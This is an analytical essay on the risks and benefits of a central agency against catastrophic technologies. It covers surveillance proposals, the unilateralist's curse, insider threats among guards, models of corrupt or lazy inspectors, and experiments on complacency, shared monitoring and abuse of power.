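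The step from resentment to mass killing is weak. Governments often survive while many of their citizens dislike them, and they usually don't respond by executing 15 per cent of the population. A reader who commented on the essay argued that a state with overwhelmingly powerful AI could ignore its dissenters. Tabarrok correctly answered that Bostrom's paper doesn't assume such technology. But a state can also survive by bribing, persuading or outvoting its opponents, and the essay has little on these milder methods.

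Tabarrok also expects the state to seek out bioweapons, killer drones and any other dangerous technology that would extend its lead over the people it governs. The state Bostrom describes would already have AI that interprets everyone's video, and possibly nuclear weapons to deter countries from breaking away.

The 1946 consultants would have replied that a body without rivals has much less reason to develop weapons. That is a good reply while the world stays united, but a weaker one if part of the world rebels. Tabarrok points out that civil wars have been among the deadliest conflicts in history.

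Finally, Tabarrok expects the state to suppress antidotes, inventions that would make a dangerous technology harmless. A cheap universal vaccine, for example, might protect people from engineered viruses better than any police force. But new industries give power to new people, as they did to merchants and industrialists in feudal Europe, and a government that fears for its position may prefer stagnation. Even a well-meaning regulator could suppress some antidotes by accident, because the same research often serves both attack and defence. A ban may also restrain the wrong people. He predicts that firms making fuel for power stations would obey an international ban on laser enrichment of uranium, but North Korea would not.

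### How much faster invention helps

Tabarrok would rather have many inventors draw from Bostrom's urn at once, so that a danger and its antidote may come out together. In his simplest example, the urn holds one dangerous ball and one protective ball, and drawing both at once removes all the danger.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the number of balls grows. Suppose an urn holds a hundred balls, including one dangerous technology and its one antidote. If inventors draw one ball at a time, the dangerous one comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together about 9 per cent of the time (9/99), and the dangerous one still comes out first about 45 per cent of the time.

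Inventing technologies faster is more promising than inventing more of them at once, because it shortens the wait for an antidote to a dangerous one. But it helps only if people can deploy the antidote as fast as they can invent it. One of Tabarrok's commenters noted that an attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok replied that relative cost is what matters. If a virus costs five dollars per infection, a vaccine at one dollar per dose might be enough.

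That comparison works better for poisons than for contagious diseases. An attacker who releases a contagious virus pays only for the first few infections, because the virus then spreads at no further cost to the attacker, while the defenders have to buy, deliver and administer every dose.

### A tyranny with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan worries more about why a world government might never end than about how it would begin. Totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life, have so far been fairly short-lived. In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), he attributes this to succession, because a totalitarian state lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. While free countries exist, the state has to let promising officials learn from them, or it falls dangerously behind. But what the officials learn can destroy their faith in the system.

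A totalitarian world government would have no free countries to learn from or keep up with, so it could isolate its future leaders completely. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. He thinks the main technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession.

In a passage from *The totalitarian threat* that he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan (2008) gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also warns that people who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks could easily help bring about this worse one.

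Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's figure comes to about 0.5 per cent per century. That is more than twice the ceiling of 1 in 500 that Beckstead and Ord calculated for natural extinction. But Caplan calls the number a guess, and it covers every route to world totalitarianism, including conquest, so it doesn't show how much risk a protection agency would add.

The Cato Institute gives two more reasons to fear a single world authority. People it harmed could not escape it by moving to another country, and voters who know too little about their national government would know even less about a global one. Both objections assume a world government with general powers. If a body governed only pathogen research, people could still move between countries for almost every other reason, and states could agree to obey it in that one area and stay independent in others.

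### Repression and the people who want destruction

Bostrom's argument for surveillance depends on the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation if they could. Ćirković objects that their number can change, and proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of them. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and is then branded a traitor and sent to a labour brigade. Years later she invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth.

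If Ćirković is right, closer state surveillance could make some people bitter enough to want mass destruction, and the growing danger would then seem to justify watching everyone even more closely. He recommends resisting totalitarianism and trying to bring radicals back from extremism, and thinks either would at least gain time.

Cruelty plausibly makes some people vengeful. It is much less clear how many of them would want to kill everyone rather than the officials who hurt them, and a novel can't settle that. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Surveillance might also stop more attackers than it creates. But if one person can use the weapon, catching most attackers isn't enough, so even a few new ones would matter.

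Ćirković does not count himself among Bostrom's opponents, and he thinks some critics have misunderstood Bostrom, including Hobson and Corry (2023) in *Existential Security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*. In Ćirković's reading, Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. This is a fair account of what Bostrom proposes, but a government might not keep to that proportion once it had the cameras, since the officials who benefit from the powers may also be the ones who estimate the threat.

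### Defence without a central agency

Some critics would rather spread protection among many parties. Peterson and colleagues compare three ways of monitoring dangerous activity. The state can watch the public, which tends to lead to abuse. The state and the public can watch each other, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. Or a network of automatic monitors can do the watching and hide everything it records from people unless the activity meets criteria that everyone agreed to beforehand. They prefer the network but say it would be difficult to build.

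William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried something similar with a system called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals, which officials could decrypt only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread just before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. The episode suggests that it is technically possible to monitor people while protecting their privacy, but also that an agency may remove the protections if it controls the system alone.

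To prevent that, Peterson and colleagues want an "active shield" against advanced weapons, in which many watchers also watch one another and act against any that malfunction. The shield's designs would be open to inspection, and all parties would switch it on simultaneously. For AI smarter than humans, they propose many separate systems that keep one another in check, as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. They accept that such checks somewhat reduce speed and efficiency.

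Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He calls this "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. According to Nielsen, Buterin emphasises making this profitable, but neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how. Companies have too little reason to supply protection that benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it. One remedy is to tax technologies that harm bystanders, but somebody must then decide how dangerous each technology is and collect the tax.

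Decentralised defence looks best in computer security. Peterson and colleagues argue that even a more intelligent attacker can't break a program with a mathematical proof of security, provided the proof's assumptions about the hardware are true. Users can adopt such software without giving any agency power over them. Few do, because they would have to replace so much existing software. Peterson and colleagues also report that even a 3 per cent loss of performance makes widespread adoption very unlikely.

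Relying on defence looks much worse where attack stays easier. To deal with bombs that anybody could make, Tabarrok suggests explosion-resistant buildings, or nuclear-powered vehicles that would let people live far apart. These would protect some people, but not existing cities. For biological weapons, Peterson and colleagues concede that preventing an attack would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They also admit that their shield has an unsolved problem. A side that finishes its part early may strike before the others are ready, and the others may strike first because they fear this.

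Decentralisation doesn't always remove the central power, either. Peterson and colleagues write that the finished shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force". Whoever could alter its rules would control something very like a powerful protection agency.

### An inspectorate without custody or police

Tabarrok still thinks moderate international policing of risky technologies is much more likely to reduce risk than a global panopticon, and he notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. An inspectorate that could license laboratories, visit them and report what it found would be a moderate form of policing. It would have no dangerous material and no police force of its own.

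Most of the case against the surveillance state would not apply to an inspectorate. It can't crush dissent or fight a civil war, and has no use for killer drones. A would-be dictator who captured it would gain files about laboratories, not about everyone. Independent countries would still exist, so totalitarian leaders would still have the outside rivals that Caplan thinks weaken them. And laboratory inspections are unlikely to make many people want to end the world.

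Complacency remains a problem with an inspectorate, and could be worse than under an agency that holds the dangerous material itself. The laboratories keep the material, so any drop in their care directly affects safety. An inspectorate is also fairly cheap to create, which makes it attractive to legislators who want to treat the problem as solved.

An agency that only inspects laboratories still exposes its staff to some temptation. Inspectors have no stockpile to steal from, but they learn which laboratories hold dangerous pathogens and which of those have poor security. If the agency keeps all its reports in one database, a single insider or hacker could obtain a list of the best targets. The agency could reduce this risk by giving each inspector access to only a few sites, but it would then find it harder to notice faults that several sites share.

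Licensing can still delay antidotes, and companies may capture the regulator. A large company might welcome expensive rules that its smaller competitors can't afford, and some of the competitors shut out may be working on vaccines. Tabarrok expects such favours to large companies to be more common than principled restraint.

A modest inspectorate may also gain more power over time. When a commenter suggested strong but temporary powers for particular dangers, Tabarrok answered that this works only with a reliable way to take the powers back. How much this worry should count depends on how hard it is to expand the agency's powers. An inspectorate that needs a new treaty before it can employ police is safer than one whose director can employ them after a budget change.

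Giving up custody does not remove the insider threat either. The material stays with companies, universities and national laboratories, whose own staff can steal it. If an inspector discovers the theft, an inspectorate without police must rely on someone else to make the arrest.

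## Simple models of when an agency lowers total risk

Even an inspectorate without custody or police would reduce some risks and create others. Simple models show how large each effect must be to outweigh the other.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. One judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the world's average temperature drops by almost 1 degree. Because any country could act alone, the most optimistic one made the decision for everyone, even though none acted selfishly.

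The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. In the model, each of N actors estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is really harmful, each actor has some chance p of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

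1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the true value of acting is −1 and the errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then acts by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with twenty.

Actors can reduce the problem by sharing information, demanding stronger evidence before they act, or letting somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias towards acting, because only one person's errors then matter. A licensing agency removes the bias in the same way and is better qualified to decide than someone chosen by height. With five actors, having one decision-maker cuts the chance of the harmful action from 58 per cent to 16 per cent. A majority vote cuts it to about 3 per cent,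 since three of the five must make the same mistake. In this model, a committee is therefore safer than a single powerful director.

It also shows a drawback of giving every member a veto. If a project's true value is +1, each of five members wrongly opposes it 16 per cent of the time, so at least one blocks it 58 per cent of the time. Critch and Krueger's suggestion that any committee member could start a shutdown has the same drawback.

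These results depend on the actors making independent errors. If all twenty countries trust the same faulty climate model, they will all make the same mistake, and so will a central authority that uses it. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that actors who allow for their own fallibility are less prone to the problem. National agencies may not help much, because the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to license it. The model covers only well-meaning actors, so it gives no reason to think an agency could stop someone who wants a catastrophe.

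Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. Much progress has come from people who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the historical record more weight. That record is a good reason not to apply the principle to every leak or invention, but it is weak evidence about actions that could kill millions, because few of the admired rebels risked deaths on that scale.

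### Adding the agency's own risk

The same formula can describe accidents and attacks. Let p now be the chance that any one laboratory, company or state causes a catastrophe in a given year. If there are 100 independent laboratories and p is 1 in 10,000 for each, the total risk is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent a year. When p is small, the total risk is close to N times p.

These numbers are only illustrative. A real risk of 1 per cent a year would mean a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century.

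Now suppose a government creates an agency that removes a share e of the risk. Because people rely on it, their carelessness multiplies the remaining risk by (1 + c). The agency also has a yearly chance a of causing a catastrophe itself, through a theft by its staff, for example, or misuse by its leaders. The total yearly risk becomes roughly

Np(1 − e)(1 + c) + a

and the agency lowers the total only if

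a < Np[1 − (1 − e)(1 + c)]

With the 100 laboratories, this gives:

| Share of risk removed (e) | Extra carelessness (c) | Outside risk that remains | Most risk the agency can add and still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2% a year | 0.8% a year |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4% a year | 0.6% a year |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0% a year | Nothing |

The less effective an agency is, the less complacency it takes to cancel its benefit. If an agency removes half the risk, its benefit disappears when complacency doubles the risk that remains. If it removes 80 per cent, complacency has to multiply the remaining risk by five. In general, if an agency removes a fraction e of the risk and complacency multiplies the remainder by 1 + c, the benefit disappears when c reaches e/(1 − e).

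The size of the outside risk matters just as much, as Hanson argued. An agency with e = 0.8, c = 1 and a risk of its own of 0.3 per cent a year would cut the total risk to 0.7 per cent if the outside risk started at 1 per cent, but raise it to 0.34 per cent if the outside risk started at 0.1 per cent.

An agency that passes this test may still have too much power. Suppose inspection alone removes 80 per cent of the risk and custody would remove 90 per cent, with no complacency in either case. Custody lowers the risk by a further 0.1 percentage points a year. If holding the stockpile adds more than that to the agency's own hazard, the government should stop at inspection, even though an agency with custody might still be better than no agency.

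It is easy to overestimate e by counting laboratories instead of risk. An agency might license 95 of 100 laboratories, but if the other five are reckless and account for half the danger, the agency can't remove more than half of the danger.

The formula has other weaknesses. It treats e, c and a as independent, although a change to the agency, such as more secrecy, will often alter all three. It also counts every catastrophe as equally bad, whether it is a pandemic that kills ten million people or a tyranny that lasts a thousand years. Nobody has a good estimate of a for any real agency.

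### Growing confidence and fixed limits

Carelessness may also grow over time if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its new technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each stage of development. After ten stages without a disaster, the company should put the chance of danger at about 26 per cent. Its growing confidence is reasonable, but that chance is still far too high if the disaster would be a pandemic.

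In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who faces a developer of this kind. The developer learns about the technology privately and wants to go further than the regulator would at the same level of confidence, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

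Under the resulting rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to begin and nothing extra for each further step, up to a hard limit. It can stop earlier if it gets bad news, but it must stop at the limit, however optimistic it has become. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research sets no such limit. In the worst case, the developer stays just optimistic enough to keep paying to continue, and the regulator's losses are unbounded.

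This is a good argument for an agency that can forbid dangerous work, rather than one that can only make it expensive. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can enforce the limit and that it creates no danger of its own (a is zero). They also find that if the regulator learns too, it should move the limit as its beliefs change, so its expertise matters. A regulator that grew confident only because the past ten years were uneventful would raise the limit for a bad reason.

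### Why more guards may give less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

Engineers often add backups to make a system more reliable. If one brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together only one time in a hundred. Sagan objects that backups are often less independent than they look. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he explains that an extra jet engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. To illustrate the trade-off, he assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures disable all the other engines. Boeing used a similar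 analysis when it chose two engines for its 777 instead of three or more.

With guards, the equivalent of the exploding engine is an insider who helps the attackers. Suppose, again for illustration, that each guard has a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop an attack and a 0.5 per cent chance of being an insider. The attack succeeds if every guard fails or if any guard is an insider. With n guards, the chance of this is

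1 − (1 − 0.1ⁿ)(0.995)ⁿ

This comes to about 10.5 per cent with one guard, 2.0 per cent with two, 1.6 per cent with three and 2.0 per cent with four. The fourth guard makes the site less safe, because three guards already stop nearly every outside attack and the fourth is one more person who might be a traitor.

Better vetting would help far more than getting the number of guards exactly right. If the chance that a guard is an insider were 5 per cent, the best number of guards would be two, and attacks would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. If that chance were 0.05 per cent, the best number would be four, and the risk would be about 0.2 per cent.

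The harm from extra guards also depends on one traitor being enough to carry out an attack. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, points out that a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task. If four guards follow this rule perfectly, an attack needs at least two insiders, and the risk in the example falls from 2.0 per cent to about 0.025 per cent. This optimistically assumes that insiders don't recruit one another. Bunn adds that against three attackers, one traitor among five defenders could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be.

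Sagan also worried about shirking, in which people take less care because they expect colleagues to do the work. In his illustration, as Bunn describes it, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If the guards act independently, two of them stop 84 per cent of attacks, but five stop only 56 per cent. Six stop none, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

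The collapse occurs only if a fixed amount is subtracted from each guard's effectiveness every time a guard is added. When Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force is about 92 per cent effective with five guards and declines slowly after that. Bunn finds this more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness drops to zero after a handful of guards. He also suggests that guards may do better in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay and fight.

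Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. He applies it to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather disabled both the primary and backup rubber seals in a booster joint. Engineers had raised doubts about the primary seal, but managers approved the launch after an official reminded them of the backup. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead blames NASA's procedures for defining acceptable risk. The two explanations are compatible, since those procedures could have let managers rely on the backup.

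In *How a System Backfires*, Navid Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms at a site that keeps hiring guards until security seems adequate. Insiders made security fall after an initial rise, so the policy backfired. Shirking alone wasted money without reducing security, but it worsened the insider problem by increasing the number of recruits. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either, but it kept the site close to the point where insiders could cause one. The best remedy was to increase supervision of guards as their number grew.

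The result about shirking depends partly on the simulation's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 per cent of normal, which means the site can always make up for shirking by hiring more people. Sagan's version lets effectiveness fall to zero. The available evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth, and Bunn knew of no public data on how strong these effects are. Ted Yellman, in *Redundancy in Designs* (2006), thinks an earlier article in the same journal exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. The insider term has better support, because Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders took part in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

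Real attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to provide the missing data, so Bunn suggests collecting it from mock attacks in which both sides use equipment like that in laser tag. The guards know when these exercises are happening, so they may shirk less than on an ordinary night. Each exercise also tests the guards only against an attack of a chosen size. Bunn objects to giving a guard force a single effectiveness score because guards who reliably beat three attackers could still lose to ten.

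The argument applies to inspectors and committees as well as armed guards. A second inspectorate is useful if it looks for faults that the first one misses. If it instead reads the first inspectorate's reports and receives copies of its secret files, it catches very few new faults and adds more people who could steal the secrets.

### Paying the supervisor to tell the truth

If every watcher may be lazy or corrupt, someone has to watch them too. Economists have studied this problem mostly in firms, where a principal (such as an owner) hires a supervisor to report on an agent (such as a worker).

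Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a supervisor and a worker who can collude. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the worker, and can hide it but can't forge it. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker will offer the supervisor part of that sum to keep quiet. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it, or by changing the worker's contract so that less money depends on the report.

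Suppose a laboratory would lose $2 million if an inspector reported a leaking filter. It would pay the inspector up to $2 million to stay silent, so the agency would need to offer a reward of about that size for honest reports. If the laboratory only had to replace the filter for $20,000, a much smaller reward would be enough. Harsh penalties deter carelessness, but they also increase the bribe a laboratory is willing to pay.

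This arrangement can work before a catastrophe because the agency pays for evidence of a fault and doesn't have to wait for harm. But it needs evidence that an inspector can hand over, and no such evidence exists for a fault that nobody has thought of. It also needs an honest principal, since a government that wants to hide a weapons programme won't reward the inspector who finds it. If the laboratory belongs to a state that thinks its survival depends on the weapon, even the largest affordable reward may be too small.

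### Chains and circles of guardians

Adding a second supervisor to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second also needs watching. The title of Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the men guarding his wife. Plato had thought it absurd that the guardians of a city should need oversight.

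Hurwicz considered closing the chain into a circle. An inspectorate could watch the laboratories, an auditor could watch the inspectorate, and the laboratories could report on whether the auditor does its job. Everyone would then have a watcher without the chain going on forever. But all three might agree to leave one another alone. A laboratory that wants gentle inspections has little reason to complain about an auditor who tolerates them.

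Bruno Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, assumes that the guardians in a monitoring chain care only about material gain and that any two neighbours can strike a corrupt bargain. He concludes that if rewards and punishments have an upper limit, "no one" will guard the guardians.

The limit on punishment matters a great deal for catastrophes. An inspector can lose a job, savings and freedom, but the possible loss is much the same whether the inspector's neglect kills ten people or ten million. After a large enough disaster, there might also be no court to impose the punishment.

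Strulovici's assumption that nobody has a conscience is too strong for most real agencies. Hurwicz's own theory included "interveners", who, according to MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007), act altruistically rather than in their own interest. If each of five overseers independently has a one in five chance of being an intervener, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them is. The formula is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps that one person can act alone.

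The calculation works only if all five overseers can observe the agency's conduct directly. If they form a chain in which each reads the report of the one below, a dishonest overseer near the bottom can hide misconduct from everyone above. Several overseers with direct access are therefore safer than the same number in a chain, though each could also steal any secret designs they were allowed to see.

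### Secretly testing the monitor

An inspector may also be lazy rather than corrupt. If nearly every laboratory is safe, an inspector can report "no fault" without looking and nearly always be right. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a contract that gives the inspector a reason to look, even when looking takes effort and nobody else can see what the inspector saw.

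In the simplest version, the principal secretly tells the worker to break the rules now and then, and rewards the monitor for reports that match the secret instruction. The monitor can't tell which lapses are tests, so a monitor who guesses risks losing the reward. An agency's overseer could similarly ask a laboratory to put a vial in the wrong freezer and see whether the inspector finds it.

Suppose a thorough check costs the inspector $200 worth of effort and always finds the fault. If the overseer plants a fault in one visit in a hundred, an inspector who skips the check saves $200 and has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty for missing a planted fault must therefore exceed $20,000. If the overseer plants a fault in one visit in ten, the penalty need only exceed $2,000. The overseer also has to penalise false alarms, or the inspector could report a fault every time.

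This is the most useful of these models for rare catastrophes because it provides frequent feedback, which real disasters don't. The overseer needs to know where the fake failures are but doesn't need to catch a real one.

But Rahman's scheme has limits that matter more with viruses than with factory work. It achieves good behaviour almost all the time, but it requires a few deliberate lapses. A factory can tolerate an occasional idle afternoon, but nobody should test an inspector by leaving a real virus on a bench. The planted fault must be harmless and still look real, which is easy with a mislabelled vial of dye and much harder with a staged attempt by the agency's leaders to misuse its powers. A test also shows only whether inspectors look for the faults that the overseer thought of. And the overseer learns nothing if the laboratory warns the inspector about the test, perhaps in return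 for a lenient visit later.

Monitors may also stay silent out of fear. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an official who can threaten to retaliate against the monitor. If the government investigates only after a complaint, every investigation reveals that somebody complained, and in a small secret unit only one person may have been able to. The government can protect that person by sometimes investigating without a complaint. If complaints arrive in one month out of ten, and the government also investigates in one out of ten of the other months, the chance that an investigation followed a complaint is only 53 per cent. The extra investigations cost money, and they help only if the official's superiors are not part of the scheme.

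## Experiments on complacency, power and audits

Models like Sagan's and Rahman's depend on how much less careful people become when a safeguard protects them, how often those in charge abuse their position, and how much inspectors' work improves when someone checks it. Nobody has measured these in an agency that guards against catastrophe. But researchers have run experiments on students, drivers, workplaces and factories, and some of the results are closely relevant to how to design an agency.

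### Searching for something that is almost never there

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background, much as a baggage screener looks for knives. The observers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did.

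The tools were no harder to see in the second case. When people search for rare things, they usually find a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms. In the conference poster *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) notes that this pattern suggests people want stronger evidence before they report a target and give up sooner on a display that looks empty.

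People miss very rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches by players of a game, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the main figures. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15 per cent of searches. They spotted those 30 only 27 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches.

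Obvious remedies have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his collaborators tried seven, including forcing observers to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and observers got feedback on their answers, but it also led to more false alarms. Some misses are hasty responses, which observers can catch if they are able to correct their last answer.

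This suggests that planting harmless faults for inspectors to find, the practical version of Rahman's contract, could help. But the benefit may be narrow. In recent laboratory searches for rare letters, occasional test trials with feedback reduced misses, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. An agency that plants mislabelled vials may therefore make its inspectors better at finding mislabelled vials without making them much better at finding other faults.

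Unlike these observers, an inspector has hours instead of seconds, and usually a checklist. The experiments more closely resemble the work of the officers in Bostrom's imaginary Panopticon, who would watch feeds in which real plots were far rarer than one in a hundred.

### Two people on the same watch

Sagan worried that guards would shirk by leaving the work to one another. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested something similar with 36 people, all but one students, who ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Their tasks included checking an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this check, while the others believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same system and that only the team's result would count.

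People working alone completed about 112 of 144 possible checks on average, and people with a partner completed about 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had worked independently and as hard as people working alone, they would have covered about 137.

With so few pairs, the experimenters could easily have missed a modest advantage from having a second person. Because the automated system never failed, they could count checks but not missed failures. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured missed failures in two further experiments. People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people who worked alone, and their teams did no better than a single person.

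The problem went away when participants expected to hear how they had performed individually. They then monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and two people together found more failures than one. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a similar experiment with three groups, in which shared responsibility again led to fewer checks. Most of this evidence comes from one research group in Berlin, so repeating the experiments elsewhere, preferably with professional operators, would be very useful.

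If two inspectors sign the same report, the agency should record which freezers each of them opened and tell each what they missed, which would take little effort. It is unclear whether this would work as well on inspectors who have been in the job for ten years as it did in an hour-long experiment at a desk.

### Seat belts and careless driving

The best-known version of the argument that safeguards make people careless comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1975 he argued that car safety rules could fail because protected drivers take more risks. If so, some of the danger moves from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists, whom seat belts don't protect.

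Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested it with records from every US state and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. New York passed the first American seat belt law in December 1984, and nearly all the other states followed at different times, so they could compare states before and after their laws. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country.

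Earlier studies had reached mixed results, and some had found more deaths among people outside cars. Cohen and Einav think one reason is that drivers are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, which makes seat belts appear to cause deaths in a simple comparison. They therefore looked only at the changes in seat belt use that the laws had produced. They could reproduce some of the earlier findings of careless driving, but with this correction the effect on people outside cars became statistically insignificant.

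They did find fewer deaths inside cars. Each extra percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year, so raising use from 68 to 90 per cent would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, twice as much as laws that police could enforce only after stopping a driver for something else.

Drivers would have had to become much more careless to cancel the benefit of seat belts. Laboratory evidence suggests that a belt prevents 40 to 50 per cent of deaths among front-seat passengers in an accident. If e is the share of deaths prevented, drivers who put on a belt would lose all of that protection only if their accidents of this kind rose by e/(1 − e), which is between 67 and 100 per cent. An increase near that size should have been visible in pedestrian casualties.

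A smaller effect is still possible. The federal government expected the same rise in seat belt use to save 5,536 lives a year, far more than Cohen and Einav estimated. Slightly worse driving might explain part of the gap, and so might differences between people who buckle up willingly and people who do it to avoid a fine.

The main result has held up well. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original estimates of deaths inside cars. They then added 22 years of data and used a newer statistical method. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their replication as successful, with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths in cars under the stricter kind of law.

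Drivers do seem to respond when a rule reduces what they stand to lose by harming others. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) summarises another study by Cohen, with Rajeev Dehejia, of compulsory insurance and of "no-fault" laws, which make it harder to sue the driver responsible for a crash. The no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 10 per cent.

I would expect laboratories to behave more like the drivers with limited liability than like the drivers with belts.

  

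A director who skips a filter test mainly endangers other people, and a licence may shield her from blame for an accident. An agency can reduce this danger by keeping the laboratory fully liable for accidents even after it passes an inspection. A laboratory with a slowly failing filter also lacks the near misses that constantly remind drivers of risk.

### Leaders with more followers and more choices

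People who already want to abuse power may seek it out, so corruption among real officials doesn't show that power corrupted them. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by assigning power at random.

In their first experiment, 478 students at a Swiss business school took part, and 162 of them became leaders who divided real money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room. A leader could keep the default split, give up a little so that the followers gained more, or take an extra 50 points at a cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180. The followers had no say. The estimated chance that a leader would choose one of the two harmful options was:

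| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders made decisions over fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked everybody what a responsible leader should do, and about 3 per cent chose the harmful option. The leaders learned this result before they began. During the game, 72 of them received two more followers and later the fourth option, while the other 96 kept their original followers and options.

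Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option, 47 per cent of those with little power never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19 per cent of those who gained power. People who scored high on a personality test for honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of extra power. An agency that vets its recruits for honesty would therefore still need to watch them after promoting them.

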